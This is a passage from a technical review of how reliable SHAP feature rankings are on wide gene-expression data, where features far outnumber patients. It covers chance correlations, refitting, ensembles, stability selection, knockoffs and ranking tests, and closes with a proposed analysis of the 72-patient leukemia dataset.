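Every refitted classifier used the top four genes. *HEXA* ranked fifth, but most of the refitted classifiers didn't use it, while *FMO3* was in every classifier and ranked only ninth. The final model's SHAP values alone could not have shown that *HEXA* was less reliable than the four genes above it.

Some tests of SHAP's stability add random noise to the patients' measurements and recalculate the SHAP values without retraining the model. They usually give reassuring results, but they don't measure the effect of refitting. Suppose we add noise to a linear model's inputs, with a standard deviation one-tenth of each gene's own. If the genes' values are normally distributed, every global SHAP score rises by about 0.5%, so the ranking hardly changes, even if retraining on different patients would produce a completely different list. A high stability score is therefore hard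 to interpret unless we know whether the researchers refitted the model.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

A method that always listed genes in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable but useless for understanding the disease. Gan and colleagues found a less extreme case among clustering methods, which group samples without using labels. On data from several bee species, one method produced almost the same groups every time, with a stability score of 0.993, but it scored only 0.472 for matching the actual species, where 1 is a perfect match.

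Kim's breast cancer classifiers, built from different samples of 500 patients, gave the same prediction for about 97% of test patients. But even the best type of classifier was wrong for more than a third of patients, so the classifiers often agreed on the wrong answer.

Refitting is especially bad at exposing chance correlations because every refit reuses the same patients. If none of the 7,129 leukemia probes were related to the diagnosis, the most strongly correlated probe would still have a correlation of about 0.45 with it across 72 patients. In random subsets of 50 of those patients, that probe's correlation would stay near 0.45, typically varying by only 0.06, so it would repeatedly rank near the top. In samples of 50 new patients, its correlation would average zero.

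## Whether the top-ranked features are the right ones

To learn whether the top-ranked features are truly related to the outcome, researchers need either new patients or artificial data for which they know the answer.

### How strong chance correlations get

Even if none of the 7,129 leukemia probes had anything to do with the diagnosis, each would still have some correlation with it across 72 patients, typically about 0.12 in one direction or the other. To find how many probes would reach a given correlation $r$, we convert it to a $t$ statistic,

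$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

look up how often chance alone produces a value that far from zero, and multiply by 7,129.

| Correlation, in either direction | Expected number of unrelated probes that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |

A standard test of the strongest probe alone, with its correlation of about 0.45, would give a p-value of about 0.00008. This overstates the evidence because the test doesn't account for the probe being selected as the strongest of 7,129.

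Probes that correlate with the diagnosis only by chance look even more predictive when combined. The sum of the ten strongest, with the signs of the negatively correlated ones reversed, has a correlation of about 0.8 with the diagnosis in these 72 patients, but its correlation in new patients would average zero.

Having more patients lowers the largest chance correlation much more than having fewer features does. Gene expression levels rise and fall together, so the 7,129 probes in the leukemia data might behave like only 1,000 independent ones, but the largest chance correlation would still be about 0.39. The glioma data have over eight times as many features, but with 247 patients the largest chance correlation is only about 0.27. Golub's team searched data from just 15 adults for genes that predicted response to chemotherapy. With so few patients, the largest chance correlation among 6,817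 unrelated genes would be about 0.84.

### Why SHAP gives credit to chance features

A model trained on these 72 patients will probably use the chance probe, and SHAP will correctly report that it does.

A linear model that uses only this probe has a fitted coefficient of 0.45 when we scale the probe and the outcome to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives three scores for the probe, calculated on the training patients and on new ones.

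| Score for the chance probe | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling) | 0.41 | 0 |
| Fall in squared error from knowing the probe | 0.20 | −0.20 |

A probe with a genuine correlation of 0.45 would get the same training scores and keep them on new patients. Mean absolute SHAP values therefore can't distinguish the real probe from the chance one, even on new patients. The other two scores can, because they use the new patients' diagnoses. The chance probe's score in the last row is negative because predictions for new patients would be more accurate without it.

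The last row is a simple case of SAGE, a relative of SHAP that divides up a model's accuracy instead of its predictions. SAGE uses the Shapley formula, but the value of a coalition $S$ is the reduction in average error, or loss $\ell$, when the model knows the features in $S$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset,y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(x_S),y)\bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome, $f_\emptyset$ is the prediction with no features known, and $f_S$ is the prediction with only the features in $S$ known. When the averages are over held-out patients, a feature gets credit only if it helps predict outcomes the model was not trained on.

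This correction has two weaknesses on wide data. First, with only 22 patients in the test set, a chance probe's correlation with the diagnosis is typically off by about 0.2. If the model uses 100 chance probes, the best of them will still appear to help, with a test-set correlation of about 0.5. Second, the correction works only if the test patients are set aside before the probes are screened. If someone screens the probes using all 72 diagnoses and then sets 22 patients aside, the chance probe will look almost as good in the test set as in the training set.

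Xiang and colleagues' method, RoSHAP, also uses held-out samples, but not in a way that fixes the problem in the first row of the table. For each refit, it computes SHAP values on the samples left out and adds up the absolute values, without using those samples' true labels. Any protection against chance features therefore has to come from combining many refits. The procedure also allows users to screen the features before the first resample, which would leak information if the screening used the labels.

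Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, take a different approach, which they suggest for reducing the credit given to uninformative features. They ask how far each SHAP value could move if a few extra samples with unknown labels landed in the leaves of a tree. If a leaf contains $N$ patients, $n$ of whom have AML, adding $m$ unknown patients could change its prediction to anything between

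$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

Adding one patient to a leaf where 20 of 60 patients have AML changes the prediction from 0.333 to either 0.328 or 0.344. In a leaf with four patients, all with AML, one more patient could lower the prediction from 1 to 0.8. Leaves that small are common in wide data, so many SHAP values will have wide ranges. However, the method keeps the tree's splits fixed, so these ranges don't reflect whether a few different patients would have changed which genes the tree splits on.

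### A simulation with ten real signals

Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 samples with 1,000 features, ten of which are real signals, ordered from $x_1$, the strongest, to $x_{10}$, the weakest. They compared feature rankings from LIME, a single run of SHAP, RoSHAP with 10 and with 1,000 refits, XGBoost's gain, and information gain. XGBoost's gain measures how much the splits on a feature improve the model's fit, and information gain measures how much a feature by itself reduces uncertainty about the class.

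| Method | Real signals in the top 12 | Rank of the strongest signal | Rank of the lowest-placed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 1 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 2 | 317 |
| LIME | 6 | 2 | 999 |
| SHAP, one run | 5 | 669 | 670 |
| XGBoost gain | 3 | 5 | 707 |
| Information gain | 1 | 259 | 744 |

(The paper's text credits the single SHAP run with four signals in the top 12, but its list of ranks has a fifth in twelfth place.)

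The strongest signal scored zero in the single SHAP run, but that can't be typical of a single run, because the same feature never scored zero in the 1,000 refits. It also had a positive XGBoost gain, which is possible only if the trees split on it, and in that case SHAP would almost certainly have given it a nonzero score. The SHAP and gain columns therefore probably come from different fits. If so, differences between the columns reflect differences between models as well as between methods.

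Combining refits seems to help. Ten refits put as many signals in the top 12 as 1,000 did, and going from 10 to 1,000 mainly improved the ranks of the weakest signals. But with 1,000 refits, four of the top 12 features were still noise, even though this dataset had over eight times as many samples as the leukemia data and a seventh as many features.

Refitting the model more times on the same data can't correct for chance patterns in that data. The feature $x_{10}$ was designed to be the weakest signal, but it ranked above $x_8$ and $x_9$ in both RoSHAP rankings and in the single SHAP run. All three rankings were based on the same 600 samples, in which chance had probably made $x_{10}$ look stronger.

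Simply ranking the features by their correlation with the class would probably have done as well as SHAP here. The signals' true correlations with the class, calculated from the simulation's settings, range from 0.37 down to 0.11. With 600 samples, each measured correlation is typically off by 0.04, and the strongest noise feature reaches about 0.14. The simpler ranking should therefore put about nine of the ten signals in the top 12. It works because each simulated signal affects the class by itself. The case for SHAP is stronger when features act in combination.

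Xiang and colleagues also tested the rankings on the real leukemia data by retraining a model on only the top 1 to 15 genes from each method. The model was very accurate with RoSHAP's genes, but this is weak evidence that they were the right ones, because very different sets of genes can predict equally well.

### Correlated genes and ensembles

An earlier benchmark in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (Janizek, Dincer and colleagues, 2021) tested more complicated relationships on 240 datasets with 100 features each. Some datasets had 1,000 samples of independent features, some had 1,000 samples with groups of five features correlated at 0.99, and the rest used real gene measurements from 223 patients with AML. The team chose some features at random as the true ones and calculated an artificial outcome from them with one of four formulas. Two formulas treated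 each feature separately, and the other two combined features in pairs, by multiplying them or by checking whether one was above zero and the other below.

One study compared three linear methods, including plain correlation, with SAGE scores for XGBoost models and neural networks. It used 102,400 orderings of the features to keep sampling error small. It scored each ranking by counting how many true features it had found at every depth in the list. A score of 1 means all the true features came first, and a random order would score 0 on average.

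When the features were independent and the outcome was a simple sum, every method found the true features perfectly. When the outcome depended on pairs of features, the XGBoost models and neural networks did significantly better than the linear methods. On the real gene measurements, all the methods tended to do poorly, and their scores varied widely across datasets.

Prediction accuracy helped in choosing a type of model that ranked features well, but did not reliably help in choosing among models of the same type. In one study, researchers trained 20 models of each of three types on resampled versions of the same data. Across all 60 models, lower prediction error was associated with better rankings, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 on two datasets. Within each type, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.19, and none was significant. With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach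 about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

Explaining an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of 20 models trained on different resamples, worked better than explaining a single model. On the real gene measurements with paired features, ensembles found the true features significantly more often. Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, extended the comparison to all the dataset types and found a consistent improvement. It did not depend on the ensemble making better predictions, and it was larger than the improvement from regularization, which penalizes complicated models. Ensembles also made the scores much more repeatable, raising the average similarity between two sets of scores from 0.77 to 0.98, where 1 means the same proportions.

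Averaging over repeated training removes credit that a feature gets in only a few resamples, but not credit for a chance correlation that runs through the whole dataset. Janizek's explanation that spurious correlations cancel out while the true signal remains is therefore only partly right for wide data.

The benchmark was unlikely to reveal this problem because it had few features and many samples. With 223 patients and about 90 irrelevant features, the largest correlation expected by chance is only about 0.18. The experiments provide good evidence about correlated genes but little about picking a few real genes out of thousands.

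The scoring rule also doesn't match a laboratory's needs, because it depends only on the average rank of the true features. Suppose there are ten true features, and a method ranks five of them first and the other five last. The method would score about 0, the same as a random order, although its top five features would all be worth testing.

### The source for the claim that SHAP is unreliable

Kolberg and colleagues base their claim that post-hoc explanations are unreliable on *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). That paper is about disputes, such as when a customer wants to know why a bank refused a loan. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference set, so it can pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that European transparency laws should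 not rely on such explanations.

The paper's experiments use five datasets with 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 features, so none of them is wide. Its main illustration of "high dimensions" is an income dataset with 12 features, where four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction. The paper also accepts post-hoc methods for scientific discovery, on the grounds that everyone involved wants the most useful explanation. This reasoning applies to researchers ranking genes.

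In one experiment on diabetes data with 10 features, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. Gene rankings have the same problem when refitted models predict equally well using different genes.

The other experiment used breast cancer data with 30 features. Bordt and colleagues trained one linear model on the real diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate on test data and the second 36%, but plots of their SHAP values looked so similar that a reader could not have told from a plot alone whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

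The comparison is limited because the team judged the similarity by eye, from explanations for individual patients, and did not compare global rankings. They also rescaled every explanation so that its absolute values summed to 1. This hides any difference in overall size, which might have helped distinguish the two models.

The problem should be worse on wide data, though Bordt and colleagues did not test this. With 7,129 probes and 72 patients, a linear model can almost always classify every training patient correctly, even with the diagnoses shuffled. SHAP would then rank the probes for a model that fits its training data perfectly but has learned nothing. Kolberg and colleagues may well be right in their conclusion, but the support for it comes from studies of wide data, not from the paper they cite.

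### Attention scores as an alternative

TabPFN-Wide's attention score for a feature is the feature's attention weight for the label, averaged over all samples, layers and attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). Kolberg and colleagues tested these scores on artificial data with 50 samples and between 200 and 5,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative. They generated five datasets for each combination. In a dataset with five informative features, for example, they counted how many of those features ranked in the top five.

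In this benchmark, it is harder than in the other two to tell informative features from those that correlate with the label by chance. With 50 samples and 5,000 features, the strongest irrelevant feature has a correlation of about 0.5 with the label. The attention scores found about as many informative features as a random forest's built-in importance scores.

Matching the random forest is a modest result, however, because a larger forest, or one that considered more features at each split, might have done better. The forest had 200 trees. Under the usual setting, each split chooses from a random sample of about 70 of the 5,000 features (the square root of the total), so a given informative feature would be available for the first split in only about three trees.

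The artificial data also had no redundant features, so the test doesn't cover correlated genes, which every method handled poorly in the benchmark by Janizek and colleagues. The test didn't include SHAP either, so it can't show that attention scores are more reliable than SHAP.

Attention scores have no built-in protection against chance features either. The network uses the training patients' labels to make its predictions, so it is exposed to the same accidental correlations as any other model. The scores also don't add up to the prediction or measure how much it would change if a feature were different. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution in applying them to real biomedical data and say that a systematic evaluation is still to come. For now, attention scores can produce a list of candidate features with little computation, but those candidates need as much checking as SHAP's.

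### Published links to cancer

For real cancer data, Kolberg and colleagues checked the ten features with the highest attention scores in each of four datasets against published research.

| Cancer | Direct link to this cancer | Link to cancer in general | No known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Low-grade glioma | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Of the 40 features, 34 had some published link to cancer. The study doesn't report how many of 40 randomly chosen features would have had one. That number could also be high, because researchers have published so many papers on genes and cancer, and a link to any type of cancer counted.

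Without knowing how many irrelevant genes also have published links, a reader can't tell how strongly a link supports a gene's relevance. Suppose 95% of relevant genes have a published link, and a gene on the list has a 20% chance of being relevant before the search. If 80% of irrelevant genes also have links, finding one for this gene raises its chance only to 23%. If only 10% of irrelevant genes have links, finding one raises it to 70%.

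Searching by hand for links after seeing the list further weakens the evidence, because a determined reader can usually find one. The paper cited for a direct link between the gene *MT1F* and ovarian cancer is about a different gene, *MTA1*. Another entry understates the link, counting *MET* as having only a general link to cancer although the paper cited for it is about *MET* in glioma.

The breast cancer list is more convincing than the totals. It includes *ESR1*, the gene for the estrogen receptor, and *FOXA1* and *GATA3*, which are closely connected to it. Few of the 20,531 genes measured have such a well-established role in breast cancer, so a random list would be very unlikely to contain all three. But the model was trained to predict the cancer's subtype, and researchers often define breast cancer subtypes by the activity of a set of genes that includes *ESR1* and *FOXA1*. If these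 labels were defined that way, the list partly reflects how the labels were made.

Reviews of leukemia research also treat familiar genes as confirmation. *Recent advances in deep learning for leukemia diagnosis* describes a study that used SHAP to pick out genes in chronic lymphocytic leukemia, including *IGF1R* and *MKL1*. The review presents the result as showing that such methods can find biologically significant markers. Another review, *Putting the I in AML*, is more careful, warning that a feature can carry weight in a model without making biological sense. For example, a model that relies on the protein CD33 might be detecting real biology or a fault in the staining. The review also notes that explanations are more persuasive when they match what a specialist already recognizes. Familiar genes are therefore easier to accept than new ones, regardless of which reflect real biology.

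A better check compares the top-ranked genes with the rest. Janizek and colleagues trained an ensemble on 15,377 genes from 285 patients with AML to predict how well pairs of drugs work together. They then tested whether genes from known biological pathways appeared among the top-ranked genes more often than expected. The second most overrepresented pathway (p = 0.008) controls how blood cells mature. Using separate data on sorted blood cells, they also listed genes that are more active in immature or mature cells. The average activity of the genes in these lists was correlated with how well many of the drug pairs worked.

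This is much stronger evidence than a literature search, because the gene lists did not depend on the model's ranking. But the drug responses came from the same group of patients, so a peculiarity of that group could appear in both analyses. The evidence also supports a pathway rather than any particular gene in it, so it does not show which genes a laboratory should test first.

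## Making a ranking more dependable, and what it costs

The simplest way to make a SHAP ranking more stable is to refit the model on many resamples of the patients and combine the scores, although this does not remove chance patterns in the data.

### Combining many refits

In RoSHAP, Xiang and colleagues train each refit on a bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the patients. A gene's score in one refit is the sum of its absolute SHAP values over the other patients. Its RoSHAP score is

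$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which gene $j$ scores zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero scores, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its scores.

Suppose one gene scores about 2 in every refit, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while another scores 5 in 40% of refits and zero in the rest, so both average 2. The steady gene gets 2²/0.5 = 8. The erratic gene's scores have a standard deviation of 2.45, so it gets 0.4 × 5²/2.45 ≈ 4.1.

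The formula can give too much weight to steadiness. A gene with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 would score 10 and rank above both, although it barely affects the predictions.

Xiang and colleagues also derived a shortcut to avoid hundreds of refits. If a gene's score is the sum of many small contributions from different patients, it roughly follows a normal distribution, and a few refits are enough to estimate its center and spread. The shortcut failed on the Golub leukemia data, where a few patients accounted for most of the variation, so the team used 500 refits and estimated each distribution directly. Even where the shortcut works, a standard deviation estimated from ten refits is typically off by about 24%, which affects the RoSHAP score because its formula divides by the standard deviation.

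### Averaging over deliberately different models

Boosted trees are especially unstable when genes are correlated. If two genes carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one almost arbitrarily, and later trees tend to keep favoring it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a remedy called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages over models that made different choices:

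1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings. Each model's trees may use only a random 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one on validation data.
3. Start with the best model and repeatedly add the one whose use of features differs most from those already chosen. Stop at 30 models, or earlier if the remaining ones are too similar.
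4. Compute each model's SHAP values for the same held-out samples and average them.

DASH averages the SHAP values with their signs. If a weak gene pushes a patient's prediction toward AML in one model and toward ALL in another, the two values largely cancel. RoSHAP takes absolute values within each refit, so the values add up instead.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 samples with 50 features, arranged in groups of five with correlations of 0.9 within each group. The rankings from repeated runs of DASH had an average Spearman correlation of 0.977, compared with 0.958 for a single tuned model. DASH usually kept about 12 models and took about three times as long. Averaging 30 models that differed only in their random seeds was just as stable, so DASH's model selection was unnecessary here. It helped more on breast cancer data with 30 features, where the average correlation was 0.376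 for a single model, 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH.

The breast cancer test changed the random seeds but always used the same patients. Another simulation varied both the seeds and the data. Compared with a single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model by 86% there, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. A large part of the instability would therefore probably remain with 72 patients.

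DASH also needs a lot of data. Splitting the leukemia patients in the same proportions as the simulated samples would leave 40 for training, 12 for judging the models and 6 to explain. Twelve patients are too few to tell good models from bad ones.

Interchangeable features have no true order, and DASH gives them nearly equal scores. *The Attribution Impossibility*, which proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both stable and faithful to each model, supplies a test for ties:

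$$Z_{jk}=\frac{\bar\Delta_{jk}}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta_{jk}$ is the average difference between the two features' scores, $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and $M$ is the number of models. If $Z_{jk}$ is between −1.96 and 1.96, the features count as tied.

The paper recommends at least 25 models to keep reversals below 1%, but the number needed depends on how far apart the features are. It gives the minimum as $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the true gap. The 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of ranking two features in the wrong order. If the gap is a fifth of the standard deviation, this requires 68 models. With enough models, even a trivial gap will determine which feature ranks higher, although that gap may be specific to these 72 patients.

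### Scoring correlated genes as a group

Another way to handle correlated genes is to rank them in groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with each gene in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Under a common rule, complete linkage, merging stops before any cluster would contain two genes whose absolute correlation is below a chosen cutoff.

With 72 patients, the cutoff has to be high enough to exclude chance correlations. Even if none of the 25 million pairs of leukemia probes were related, about 200 would have a correlation above 0.5, but practically none would reach 0.7. Clustering doesn't use the diagnoses, so researchers can cluster all 72 patients' data without leaking the diagnoses.

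To score a group, we add its members' SHAP values for each patient before taking absolute values. If one refit gives gene A 0.3 and gene B zero, and the next reverses them, the genes swap ranks but their group scores 0.3 both times.

Group scores don't show which gene to test first. They also depend on the cutoff used to form the groups, because a large group can add up many small scores. Agreement within a group is weak evidence too, because if one gene matches the diagnosis by chance, the genes correlated with it will tend to match as well.

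Using the correlations between genes can also make ordinary association tests more sensitive. In *Modeling Dependence in Omics Association Analysis via Structured Co-Expression Networks* (2025), standard tests had low sensitivity with 500 samples and seemed to need more than 2,000. CoReg, a method that models groups of related features, was sensitive with 500, though 500 is still seven times the size of the leukemia study.

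### Comparing with shuffled diagnoses

To find out how high genes score by chance, researchers can shuffle the diagnoses among the patients and repeat the entire analysis, including any screening and tuning. After each shuffle, they record the highest score any gene reached. With 99 shuffles, a gene passes at the 5% level if at most four of the recorded scores match or exceed its own.

If no gene is related to the diagnosis, the chance that any gene passes is at most 5%, however few patients there are. This assumes that the patients are interchangeable apart from their diagnosis. If the samples came from two hospitals, researchers should shuffle the diagnoses within each hospital, or a difference between the hospitals could be mistaken for a difference between diseases.

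The test is strict, so it will miss many weak genes in studies with fewer than 100 patients. Strong genes make it even stricter, because they receive most of the attribution in the real data and leave less for weaker genes. Shuffling removes this effect, so the baseline for weaker genes is too high.

A less strict version compares counts, as Golub's team did. Their results suggest that chance could account for up to about a quarter of the genes that passed their threshold.

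### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed how selection frequencies can limit the number of false findings. As *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) describes, the method repeatedly draws a random subsample of the patients, applies a selection method to it, and keeps the features it selects more often than a cutoff $\pi$. If each subsample is half the patients and yields $q$ of the $p$ features, the expected number of false positives $V$ satisfies

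$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With the top 15 of 7,129 probes from each half and a cutoff of 60%, the limit is 0.16 false positives.

The formula works because the two halves of a split share no patients. If a gene is in 60% of all the lists, it must be in both halves' lists in at least 20% of the splits. An irrelevant gene gets into one list with probability $q/p$ and into both with probability $(q/p)^2$, so the chance that it is in both lists in at least 20% of splits is at most $(q/p)^2/0.2$. Adding this up over $p$ genes gives the limit. This assumes that all irrelevant genes are equally likely to be selected, which may not hold when genes are correlated.

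Stability selection works with any selection method, including a SHAP ranking. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, combined it with boosting for data with far more features than samples. *An update on statistical boosting in biomedicine* (2017) cautions that the selected features may not correspond to any single model the original method could have produced.

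The limit is easy to meet even on wide data, but genes that are truly related to the diagnosis may not pass. Suppose we rank genes by their correlation with the diagnosis. The strongest irrelevant probe in 72 patients, which has a correlation of about 0.45, would be in the top 15 in about a third of the halves. To be in the top 15 in 60% of the halves, a gene needs a correlation of about 0.52 in the 72 patients. The table gives the approximate chance that a gene reaches this correlation.

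| True correlation with the diagnosis | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 99% |

These figures assume that few genes with a real signal compete for the 15 places. In the leukemia data, hundreds of genes differ between the two diseases, so even genes that differ strongly may miss the cutoff.

In *A Stability-Oriented Biomarker Selection Framework Synergistically Driven by Robust Rank Aggregation*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) object that subsampling makes an already small sample smaller. They instead combine five simple rankings and then fit a lasso, a linear model that gives most features a coefficient of zero. They repeated both steps inside each training set, so the test patients' diagnoses could not influence which features were selected. But each training set contained about 65 of the 72 leukemia patients, and any two shared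 about 58, so high stability across these sets is weak evidence of stability in a new group of patients. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives.

The best cutoff depends on the number of samples. In simulations by Hédou, Marić and colleagues (*Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, 2024), a 30% cutoff worked best with fewer than 75 samples, and an 80% cutoff worked best with more than 500. The formula above gives no protection at 30%, because it requires a cutoff above 50%. On real data on COVID-19 severity, a 50% cutoff selected no features, while a 30% cutoff gave a ROC-AUC of 0.85.

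The Stabl method sets its cutoff from the data. It adds artificial features unrelated to the outcome, counts how many pass at each cutoff, and picks the cutoff with the lowest estimated share of irrelevant features among those selected. In five clinical studies with 1,400 to 35,000 features, it selected between 4 and 34, in under an hour on a 32-processor machine. In simulations, its estimate was always higher than the true share. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the artificial features behave like the real irrelevant ones.

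### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features. They have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but add no information about the outcome. A researcher trains a model on the originals and copies together, then subtracts each copy's importance, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, from its original's to get $W_j$. An irrelevant feature is as likely to be less important than its copy as more important, so the number of copies that exceed their originals by a given margin estimates how many irrelevant features exceed their copies by that margin.

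The method selects the genes with $W_j\ge t$, using the smallest margin $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le\alpha.$$

This guarantees that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the selected genes are false positives. But the numerator is at least 1, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the method must select at least ten genes or none. If only five genes matter, it will usually find nothing, even if all five are obvious.

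*Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that researchers can't validly change $\alpha$ after seeing the result. *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025) found that knockoffs detected fewer real features than its own methods when samples were small, signals were weak or $\alpha$ was strict. It suggests that the ratio above varies too much when few features pass.

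Wide data also make realistic copies hard to produce. The software has to estimate how all 7,129 genes vary together, and it can't do this from 72 patients without strong assumptions. The more powerful variant in *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) requires fewer features than samples, so researchers could use it on the leukemia data only after discarding about 99% of the genes. With fewer than 100 patients, the guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the copies, and power is usually low.

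### Testing the order of the ranks

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether sampling error could have changed the order of a model's top features. Their procedure compares the top-ranked feature with every feature below it. If its importance is significantly higher than all of theirs, the procedure repeats the test for the second-ranked feature, and so on until a test fails. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the ranks confirmed by then are correct.

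In the simplest case, the p-value for two neighbors in the ranking comes from an ordinary two-sided test of the difference between their scores. If the scores are 0.050 and 0.046, each with a standard error of 0.001, the p-value is 0.005. It rises to 0.48 if the second score is 0.049. The test doesn't need a separate correction for the 25 million pairs of probes, and such a correction would leave it with hardly any power. It assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal, with known variances.

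For a black-box model, software can keep sampling orderings until it has confirmed the top 15, so having few patients doesn't limit the test's power. Testing repeatedly until a result is significant inflates the error rate, so Goldwasser and Hooker provide a version of the test that accounts for this. But the guarantee covers only this model and its reference set, so the test would confirm the top gene of a model trained on shuffled diagnoses just as readily.

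### MinShap and sub-SAGE

A gene can have a high Shapley value only because it carries the same information as a more important gene. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly affects the outcome. When the scores measure the reduction in prediction error, the three Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. MinShap replaces the average over feature orderings with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. It keeps only $X_3$ because the other two features don't reduce the error in every ordering.

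MinShap limits the chance of wrongly selecting any given irrelevant feature to $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, that still allows about 356 false positives among 7,129 irrelevant probes. Correcting for this would raise the selection threshold from 2.4 to 4.9 standard errors. The guarantee also assumes that the outcome doesn't affect any of the features, which is hard to defend for gene expression because diseases change gene activity.

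Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap with 200 features, 16 of them informative, and 200 to 500 samples. It kept false positives under control, but with few samples it missed many of the informative features. Variants that combined evidence from several orderings did better. None of these datasets had more features than samples, so with 72 patients and thousands of genes, MinShap would probably detect very few of the informative genes. The test used 24 orderings and trained a new model for every feature in each ordering, which came to 4,800 models, and the same procedure on the leukemia data would require about 171,000.

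Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, use held-out outcomes to measure feature importance. Their method, sub-SAGE, is a shortened version of SAGE. It measures how much a feature improves predictions when used alone, with one other feature, and with all the others. Bootstrapping the held-out samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the feature's importance.

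They applied it to an XGBoost model that predicted obesity from 3,000 features, mostly genetic variants, in 64,000 people. They used a SHAP-based score to identify promising variants, then checked three of them and a randomly chosen variant on 20,000 new people.

| Variant | Why the team checked it | 95% interval for sub-SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| rs17817449 | Highest SHAP-based score among the variants | 0.0006 to 0.0016 |
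| rs13393304 | Fourth highest | 0.00014 to 0.00073 |
| rs2820312 | Sixth highest | −0.00007 to 0.00030 |
| rs7318381 | Randomly chosen | −0.00001 to 0.00006 |

Earlier studies had linked the first two variants to obesity. The third had about half the SHAP-based score of the first, but its interval includes zero.

The intervals are approximate and apply to one feature at a time. Johnsen and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can lose power as the number of features in the model grows relative to the number of samples, and they deliberately kept this ratio at 0.027. A model with 100 genes, checked on 22 patients, would have a ratio of 4.5, about 170 times higher. Johnsen and colleagues also assume that the features are independent. They filtered the variants to make this plausible, but it would not be plausible for gene expression.

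### A full analysis of 72 patients

For the leukemia data, the most practical combination is stability selection with TreeSHAP, a shuffled baseline and a second cohort. Researchers should fix the model settings, the list length of 15 and the 60% cutoff in advance.

1. **Split the patients.** Make 250 random splits into two halves of 36, keeping the proportions of ALL and AML as equal as possible. Train a boosted tree model on each half, for 500 refits in total. Letting each tree see only a random tenth of the genes gives correlated genes more chances to appear.
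2. **Select inside each half.** Any screening or tuning that uses the diagnoses must use only the 36 training patients.
3. **Explain the other half.** Compute SHAP values for the 36 held-out patients, with the 36 training patients as the reference set. List the 15 genes with the highest mean absolute values, leaving out any that score zero.
4. **Count.** Record the share of the 500 lists that contain each gene, and keep the genes above 60%. If the aim is to find groups of correlated genes, replace genes with groups from step 3 onward.
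5. **Shuffle.** Shuffle the diagnoses and repeat steps 1 to 4, 99 times. Record the highest frequency each time, and drop any gene whose own frequency is matched or exceeded in more than four shuffles.
6. **Check new patients.** Test only the surviving genes in a second cohort, and require each to differ in the same direction as before.

Explaining predictions for held-out patients avoids describing the model only on patients it has memorized. Steps 4 and 5 protect against genes that rank highly by chance. For genes ranked by correlation alone, the shuffles would give a cutoff of about 54%, close to the 60% from stability selection.

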